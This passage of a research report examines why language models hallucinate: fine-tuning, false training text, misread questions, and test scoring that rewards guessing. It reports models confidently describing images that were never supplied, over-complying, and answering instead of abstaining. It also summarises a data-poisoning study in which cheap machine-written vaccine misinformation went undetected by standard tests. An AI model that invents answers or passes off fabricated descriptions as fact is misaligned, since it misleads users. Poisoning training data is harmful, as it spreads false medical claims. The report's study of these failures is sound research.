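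The damage was greatest when every fact in the set was unknown. At its best point in training, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had always got right. Once it had learned the whole set, it correctly answered only 55.8% of them. Because the researchers varied the data themselves, the experiment supports a causal claim, but only for one model and for short factual questions.

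Later studies have reproduced the effect. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found it in more varied instruction data. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found it in small Qwen and Llama models. When half the training facts were unknown to the model, accuracy on facts that it had previously answered reliably fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable.

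This has at least two possible explanations. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might teach a model to answer even when it lacks the information, which is how Gekhman and colleagues interpret their results, or the new facts might overwrite old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested these ideas by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with realistic names cut the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million about places with codes cut it by at most 4.

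The result suggests that facts about similar names interfere with each other. If the model had merely picked up a habit of answering, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, saw similar interference in a small model trained only on biographies of invented people. Fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones. Although every training biography was correct, the model also became overconfident about people who were not in its training text as soon as it began to learn facts about those who were.

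### False statements in the training text

A misconception that many documents repeat can become a probable answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common false belief. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people wrongly believe that this causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people did so for 94%. Refusing to answer counted as truthful.

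Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form. This would be expected if they had learned common falsehoods more thoroughly. But the researchers had selected many of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, so 58% was not a typical score. They also did not trace the answers to particular documents. The results are mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2021, which predate most of today's post-training methods.

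Experiments that plant falsehoods in training data give more direct evidence. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a widely used training dataset with medical misinformation written by a language model, and trained new models on it. In one experiment they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 articles that cost about $5 in total to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than one trained on the original data.

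The poisoned models did as well as the others on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The experiment shows that false text can cause false answers, but the models were small, with at most a few billion parameters. The false articles also all concerned one subject, so they may have made up a much larger share of the text on that subject than of the whole dataset.

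Models can also learn errors from their own outputs. Reinforcement learning often scores only a reasoning model's final answer. If that answer is right, training also reinforces any false statements in the steps that led to it. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after placing the mountain in Arizona.

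Researchers trained six open models on factual questions, collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, and turned each statement into a multiple-choice question. After training had reinforced a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements from questions kept out of training, so it is unlikely that the models had just become more confident in general.

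In a further test with one set of questions, whether the model later corrected the false statement made almost no difference. A correction that helps a reader may therefore do little to prevent the model from learning the error. The multiple-choice questions don't show how often the models would state these falsehoods unprompted, but the false statements also became more probable as free text. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim, so there were many false claims for training to reinforce.

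### Uneven coverage and common associations

A training set can contain only true statements and still cover the world unevenly. Much more text exists in English than in most other languages, and more about some countries than others. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, whose training data are public, in several languages and found that how often a fact appeared strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. Moayeri and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, found systematic differences in recall between parts of the world.

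Poor recall and frequent hallucination are different things, so models do not necessarily hallucinate more in languages with less text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated hallucination rates for open models in 30 languages. Answers in languages with more online text contained more hallucinated tokens in total because the answers were longer. After adjusting for length, the study found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and how much online text it has. The estimates relied on an automatic detector, which makes mistakes and whose accuracy may vary between languages. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat lower accuracy in a language as proof of more frequent hallucination.

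Uneven coverage can also slant an answer without making it false. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists biased data as a cause of hallucination, and its example is models that respond to Arabic prompts with Western foods and names, such as ravioli and Roseanne. A story about a woman called Roseanne who eats ravioli in Cairo may be a poor response to an Arabic prompt, but it presents nothing false as fact. Stating that ravioli is a traditional Egyptian dish would be a hallucination. This kind of bias matters for other reasons, but it is weak evidence about why models make things up.

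Bias causes errors more directly when a model favours a familiar statement over the right answer. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. If the first were "Paris hosted a trade fair" and the second "Paris is the capital of France", the second would be true but wouldn't follow from the first.

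The models, which included GPT-3.5, LLaMA and PaLM, were more likely to classify a second sentence as following from the first if the second had probably appeared in their training data. This happened even when the researchers replaced the first sentence with an unrelated one. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, because the models tend to affirm statements attested in the training text. Replacing the names in both sentences with others of the same kind also changed the models' answers, although the logic stayed the same.

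These experiments changed the prompts but not the training data. The researchers estimated only indirectly which statements had appeared in training, by asking the models whether each statement was true. The results therefore show that familiarity can override the evidence in a prompt, but training frequency is only a likely reason. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how frequent associations can override this evidence, and tests it with a set of questions called TrapQA.

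### Why the model answers anyway

Defects in the data can explain why a model lacks the right answer or favours a wrong one but, like the first explanation, they don't explain why it answers at all. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly argues that a model with limited capacity will naturally forget some facts, but that this doesn't explain why it so often hallucinates instead of answering "I don't know".

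The invented references are a good example. Smith and colleagues sent 912 requests, many of them on obscure topics, and recorded only one refusal. Their prompt asked for ten references and forbade any commentary, which strongly discouraged the models from saying that they could give only three. This helps explain why there were so many bad references, though rarity helps explain why they were bad in the first place.

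A general tendency to satisfy requests may also contribute to hallucination. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified a small group of neurons, the basic computing units of a model, whose activity predicted hallucinations. When they amplified that activity, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions, which they call over-compliance. Over-compliance could lead a model to supply an answer when its training text contained none, but the experiment doesn't show how much everyday hallucination it causes.

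Post-training can make a model more or less likely to abstain when it doesn't know an answer. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, rewarding reasoning that contained a false statement made the models about 7% less likely to abstain when later asked about it. Gekhman and colleagues increased abstention by changing the fine-tuning answers to "I don't know" for facts the model didn't know. At its best stopping point, the model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43% right. The model trained on the altered set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right.

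Out of every 100 questions, the first model therefore gave 43 correct answers and 57 wrong ones. The second gave about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, and abstained on the other 41. It gave about 7 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones, even though the altered set contained fewer facts than the original.

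## The third explanation: the question is misunderstood

A model can have the right information and still give a false answer because it answers a different question from the one the user meant. Accounts for the public usually call this misunderstanding the question, but the phrase covers four different failures:

- The question has several meanings. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.
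- The question lacks information that the model needs. A user asks what a chart shows, but the image failed to upload.
- The question contains a false premise. "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" has no right answer, because he won it mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect.
- The question is clear, but the model follows a familiar association. A user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car behind.

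Clearer wording would prevent some of these failures, but the car-wash question is clear already.

### Questions with several meanings

Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2020 that over half of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, had several plausible answers. They wrote out the possible readings of each question and published them as a dataset called AmbigQA.

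*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 of these questions. Of the questions, 575 were ambiguous, with about four readings each on average. The researchers first asked the models the questions in the ordinary way and had another model classify the replies. They then asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

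In the ordinary setting, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time and rarely asked what the user meant. The Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when the researchers asked the models to judge whether those questions were ambiguous, most labelled between 55% and 80% of them ambiguous. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't act on it.

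Those percentages are weaker evidence of recognition than they appear, because several models also labelled more than half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones without recognising anything. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly labelling roughly 90% of the unambiguous questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

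Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but it made the models even less likely to ask for clarification and more likely to label questions unambiguous. The passages may have worked as a sign that an answer was available.

A model can misread a question without hallucinating. If a user asks who starred in *Annie*, meaning the 2014 film, and the model names the star of the 1982 film, the answer is unhelpful but still true if it specifies the 1982 film. The model hallucinates if it names the 1982 actress as the star of the 2014 film.

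### Questions that lack information

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. None of the chatbots searched the web or asked where the user had seen the letters.

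Missing context can't fully explain these answers, although the question does lack context and ChatGPT began by noting that the meaning depends on it. A model that had only picked the wrong field would have given a real expansion from that field, but these chatbots invented theirs. The expansion of a little-known abbreviation is an arbitrary fact, much like a birthday, and the chatbots could have declined to answer a question about either.

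Users also often supply the necessary information in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split each of 600 complete instructions into short messages. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. One arithmetic problem asks how long a boy called Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further detail per message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then may say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting.

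The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. On average, the models scored 39% lower, in relative terms, when they received the instruction in pieces rather than whole. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models scored about 95% as well as on the original instruction, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

Each model attempted each task ten times so the researchers could separate ability from reliability. They measured ability by the score near the top of the ten attempts (the 90th percentile) and unreliability by the gap between that score and one near the bottom (the 10th percentile). Splitting the instruction reduced ability by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still do the task, but their success on a given attempt depended much more on luck.

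Laban and colleagues trace this to early guesses. The models tended to propose full solutions before they had the details, fill the gaps with assumptions, and rely on those answers even after the user supplied the missing facts. This resembles the snowballing described earlier, except that the first error comes from a guess about what the user wants. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

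A later model had the same weakness. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with GPT-5.2, whose average score fell from 92.7% to 48.5%. They argue that the model fails to work out what the user wants, rather than failing at the task itself, and express this as a sum over the possible intentions behind a conversation:

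P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of the requests it interprets correctly and fails at all the others. If it interprets only half of all requests correctly, it will succeed 47.5% of the time, and getting better at the tasks themselves can add at most 2.5 percentage points.

To test this, Liu and colleagues had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete instruction, following general rules drawn from a few earlier failures. GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%. The rewriting added no facts about the task, so the original conversations must have contained enough information to answer correctly in many of the cases GPT-5.2 had got wrong.

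This result is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments, that no model can recover details the user has left out. That is true early in a conversation, but the simulated user reveals every detail by the end unless the model solves the task sooner. Ordinary misunderstanding better explains the final errors, given their observation that models often take a user's next fragment as confirming an earlier assumption when the user means it as a correction.

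Most of these scores measure whether a task succeeded, and a faulty program is not a hallucination. The answer "three hours" becomes a hallucination if the model still gives it after the user mentions the melting, because it then contradicts the prompt.

### Missing images

Sometimes the missing information is an entire file. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested frequently described images that nobody had supplied, without expressing doubt. A user whose upload has failed may get a confident description instead of a warning. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination because the model invents the input itself rather than a detail of it. Under this report's broader definition, it is a hallucination because the model presents a false description as fact.

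OpenAI tests for this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counting an attempted answer as deceptive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deception rate of 87% for o3 and 9% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The two models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement.

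The problem returned a few months later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these rates for attempted answers to questions with missing images:

| Output instructions | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following format instructions more strictly. A model told to output only an integer can't report that the image is missing without disobeying the user. This is a reasonable explanation for the difference between the two rows, but GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer more than half the time when the format was lenient.

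*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that ordinary training data contain no questions with absent or mismatched images, so models never learn how to handle them. The model then fills in the most likely image for the question, such as a bar chart when asked about a chart's highest bar, and answers about that. OpenAI's use of requests with content removed fits this hypothesis, although the company did not test it separately.

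### False premises

Some tests use questions written specifically to contain false premises. For example, *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used automatically generated questions about images, with false premises sorted into three main types and thirteen subtypes. The models tested struggled to recognise the false premises but improved significantly after training on the task.

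Artificial questions with false premises can be easier to spot than real ones, because their wording may reveal them. CREPE, a 2023 dataset, avoids this by using questions that people asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of them contain a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on CREPE and found that they answered these questions as fluently as sound ones. The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two apart, scoring between 0.49 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

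Asking the models directly about the premises helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, so it mostly accepted both. Classifiers that used the models' internal activity did better, scoring 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 for one that used only the question's words. The internal activity therefore appears to contain an only moderately reliable sign of a false premise, which doesn't reach the models' answers.

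*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes an earlier study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the questions more strongly assumed they were true.

One remedy is to have the model check every premise before it answers. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) warns that unreliable checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse, and that most real questions have sound premises. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions contain a false premise, and a checker catches 70% of those but wrongly objects to 20% of the rest. It will catch 7 false premises and raise 18 mistaken objections. Many tests have a much higher share of false premises than real conversations do, which makes this problem harder to see.

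A model that answers "1921" to the question about Einstein and relativity hallucinates, because its answer affirms something false. The user introduced the falsehood, but probably without knowing it.

### Clear questions and familiar associations

The car-wash question is clear and complete, and it contains no false information. Hu and colleagues explain the wrong answer as a competition between two cues. "50 meters" favours walking because training text often links short distances with walking, while "car wash" favours driving because the car has to be there.

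In their mathematical model, a prompt activates a cue, the cue leads to a task (such as choosing how to travel a given distance), and the task produces an answer. They call each combination of cue and task a path. In the simplest case there are only two, a shortcut and the right one, and the result is approximately

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(right answer) ≳ (Fₛ ÷ Fᵣ) × (Cₛ ÷ Cᵣ)

The symbol ≳ means "is at least about". Fₛ and Fᵣ are the frequencies of the shortcut path and the right path in the pretraining text, and Cₛ and Cᵣ are the probabilities that each path gives to its own answer. If the shortcut is ten times as common and Cₛ equals Cᵣ, the wrong answer is about ten times as likely as the right one.

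This result depends on the assumption that, once the two paths are active, the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the odds between them. If details in the prompt favoured the right path by 20 to 1, they would outweigh the shortcut's tenfold advantage and make the right answer twice as likely as the shortcut's. Hu and colleagues say the assumption best describes cues that rarely occur together in training text. They also give a more general version in which the prompt can shift the odds by a limited amount, and the shortcut wins only if its advantage in frequency is large enough. That version resembles McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian account of the cipher errors, in which a common answer can beat one that fits the prompt better.

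To test the idea, the researchers built TrapQA, a set of questions that models had to answer without web search. The larger part contains 2,925 questions about scientists. The researchers paired scientists with very similar careers, and for each pair Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

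The researchers also checked whether the models knew the deciding facts by asking them, in separate conversations, whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. The table gives the results for four models, each at two levels of reasoning.

| Model and reasoning level | Error rate, all questions | Error rate when both facts were known | Share of errors made with both facts known |
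|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

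In six of the eight rows, the model had answered both factual questions correctly for more than half of its errors. Models had answered both incorrectly for at most 5.5% of errors. The factual questions needed only a yes or no, so some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and "known" may overstate what the models knew. Gemini's low error rates should also be read with caution, because Gemini wrote the questions.

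When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight rows had no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. The models could therefore understand the descriptions, including words such as "never", and compare two people. They had trouble recalling the deciding fact and applying it at the same time. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 slightly, but did not help Gemini.

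The evidence that training frequency causes these errors is weaker. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred the more familiar name. GPT-5.2 at its high setting had an error rate of 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that narrower associations matter instead, such as the link between a person and a prize. They could not measure how often these associations occur in the models' training text, so this part of their explanation is untested.

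The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices, built from common word associations. In one, a user is documenting a toll error for the payroll department. Payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund. The user should give payroll a copy, but one model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. On 42% of the questions, at least one of the four models failed. The questions were designed as traps, so these are not error rates for ordinary requests.

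Hu and colleagues count all these errors as hallucinations. Under the definition used here, naming Einstein as a physicist who never won the Nobel Prize is a hallucination because it is false and the model presents it as fact. Bad advice, such as telling someone to walk to a car wash, is a hallucination only if the model supports it with a false statement.

### Counting letters

DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK can look like a misread question too. The question is clear, but the model receives the word as four tokens and cannot inspect the letters inside a token such as EEP. To count letters, it must have learned from its training text how each token is spelled. Similarly, a person who hears a word has to recall its spelling before counting the letters.

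Kalai and colleagues therefore class letter counting as an error caused by poor representation rather than a missing fact. A model that answers at once has to recall the spelling and count the letters while computing a single token. Reasoning step by step separates these tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out, each letter became a separate item in the text it was continuing, and the model could then count them one by one. This still fails if the model misspells the word. Rephrasing the question would not help much unless the user asked the model to spell the word first.

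### Misreading the question or answering anyway

Researchers can test whether a model misread a question by changing something other than the question and seeing whether the answer improves. In TrapQA, supplying the scientists' profiles nearly eliminated the errors, so the models had interpreted the question correctly. In OpenAI's test, relaxing the output instructions cut GPT-5.2's rate of attempted answers from 88.8% to 54%, although the images were still missing. That suggests the model could often detect that the images were missing but answered because the instructions required it to.

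The case for misreading is stronger when a user corrects an assumption and the model treats the correction as agreement. It is also fairly strong for false premises, since the models tested on CREPE mostly accepted them even when researchers asked about them directly. The evidence is mixed for ambiguous questions, because the models that recognised ambiguity also tended to label clear questions as ambiguous.

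Recognising a flawed question does little for the user if the model answers it anyway. OpenAI reported that on AbstentionBench, a test that includes underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful, and common tests make the problem worse by giving no credit for asking for clarification. The over-compliance that Gao and colleagues described could also lead models to answer such questions.

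Liu and colleagues defend early guesses as a rational response to this training and point out that users usually expect a provisional answer rather than a series of questions. A model can give such an answer without hallucinating if it states its assumption, for example by saying that Jay needs three hours if no snowballs melt.

### How much blame belongs to the user's wording

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tried to divide hallucinations between the prompt and the model. They tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 with several styles of prompt and defined

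prompt sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |Hᵢ − H̄|

Here n is the number of prompt styles, Hᵢ is a model's hallucination rate with the i-th style, and H̄ is its average rate across all n styles. If a model hallucinates at rates of 10%, 20% and 30% with three styles, its average is 20% and its prompt sensitivity is about 6.7 percentage points. Model variability is the matching measure across models, with the prompt fixed. The median was 7.9 points for prompt sensitivity and 5.7 for model variability.

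The study attributes hallucinations mainly to the prompt when prompt sensitivity is above the median and model variability is below it. This can't show how much prompts contribute to hallucinations overall, because about half of any set of scores lies above its median, however small the scores are. The prompt styles also included techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, which can help even when the question is clear. A high sensitivity score therefore shows that the prompt affected the result, but not that the user wrote it badly.

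A fairer division depends on what the user could have known. Only the user knows which *Annie* they mean or where they saw the letters PGGB, and leaving that out makes a useful answer harder to give. But a user may not notice that an upload has failed, and people often ask questions because they don't know enough to spot a false premise. They also have no reason to expect a model to have trouble with a question about a car wash or the letters in a word. Even when a question is poorly worded, the model doesn't have to invent an expansion for PGGB, since it could ask for context or say that it doesn't know.

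Users can still reduce the risk by giving all the details at once. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with instructions split into two to eight messages, and both became much less reliable with as few as two. Repeating the details later helps less. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the details arrived one by one, 76.6% when the user also restated them all at the end, and 90.9% when the same details were all in the first message of a new conversation.

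## A rival explanation: training and testing reward guessing

None of the three parts of the usual explanation accounts for why a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still do this after post-training because of how developers test them. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure, and developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

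Arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores, but there is weaker evidence that models hallucinate because companies build them to score well.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

If a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right, then under right-or-wrong scoring, answering earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever its estimates of the possible answers, as long as abstentions always earn zero and some answer could be right.

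A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If p is the probability that the answer is right and L is the number of points that a wrong answer costs, then

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

With p at 0.3 and L at 3, the average is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, so the model does better to abstain. Answering and abstaining earn the same when p = (1 − p) × L. Writing t for the probability at which this happens gives

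L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a penalty of 3.

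The best threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Penalties for errors are an old idea in school exams and statistics, but tests of language models have usually applied them without stating them in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which do state the penalty there. A model could then guess or abstain according to the instructions.

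### Two models on the same test

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrates how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In their plain-language account, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025:

| Response | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than the newer model. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would be enough to reverse the ranking.

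Kalai and colleagues ran the test again for the *Nature* paper. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When they told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should guess if unsure, its abstentions fell to 1.5%. Its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%, close to o4-mini's 20.2% and 79.3% under the same instruction.

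The instruction did not change what GPT-5-mini had learned in training, yet it nearly quadrupled the model's wrong answers. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. This is good evidence that the two models' error rates differed mainly because one was more likely to answer, not because it had learned less. It doesn't show what in their training caused that difference.

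### What the main tests reward

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential tests, eight of them from the 2025 versions of two widely used leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing a falsehood. This is an inference from the instructions, since Kalai and colleagues did not test how the grader scored such replies.

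The review supports the claim that popular tests favour guessing, but many of those tests have little to do with recalling facts. A failed software fix in SWE-bench is usually a mistake rather than a hallucination, and a wrong choice in a multiple-choice exam doesn't closely resemble an invented dissertation title. These tests can cause hallucinations only if the habit of always attempting an answer carries over from exam problems to ordinary factual questions. That is plausible, but the review doesn't test whether it happens.

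### Telling models the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scoring discourages developers from adopting a known remedy. They used SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy was a consistency check. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

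The table gives average scores per question, with and without the check. The accuracy columns come from questions asked without any mention of scoring. For the other two columns, the prompt included the scoring rule, which was equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score at penalty 1, no check | Score at penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
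| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for all four models, yet a developer would reject it in every case if they looked only at accuracy and adopt it if they looked at the penalised score.

Most of this effect came from the penalty. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still improved every score. Stating the rule also raised the penalised scores of all four models without the check, from 0.02 to 0.22 in Grok 4's case. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check raised accuracy by one or two points under an open rubric with no penalty. But they used a different procedure there, having each model pick the better of its two answers because the rule was never to abstain.

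At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models abstained more often, but without the check their average scores were below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. If hallucination were only a rational response to the scoring rule, a model told about a heavy penalty should not lose points on average. Either these models poorly estimated their chances of being right, or training had given them a tendency to answer that the instruction only partly overcame.

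The experiment varied the prompts and the scoring but not the training. It therefore supports the claim that accuracy scores make a useful remedy look bad, but it does not show whether such scores made these models guess.

### Guessing in late 2026

Newer models have replaced all of those above. A better source for late 2026 is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models in the launch results were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

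The firm's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In this formula, the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly when it could have abstained.

Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score, shows the difference this makes. At its maximum effort setting, it answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, which is roughly 57%. But someone who asked it these questions would get a wrong answer only about one time in eight.

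Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026 and ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had rates of 4%. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't imply broad knowledge.

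The rate can also change quickly between a company's models. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

All these models learned to predict text and lack some facts. The wide range of rates suggests that how a developer trains a model strongly affects what it does when it lacks an answer, as expected if the guessing explanation is right. But the figures don't show which part of training matters. They also count against any strong claim that leaderboards force developers to build models that guess, because Google competes on the same leaderboards as OpenAI and Anthropic.

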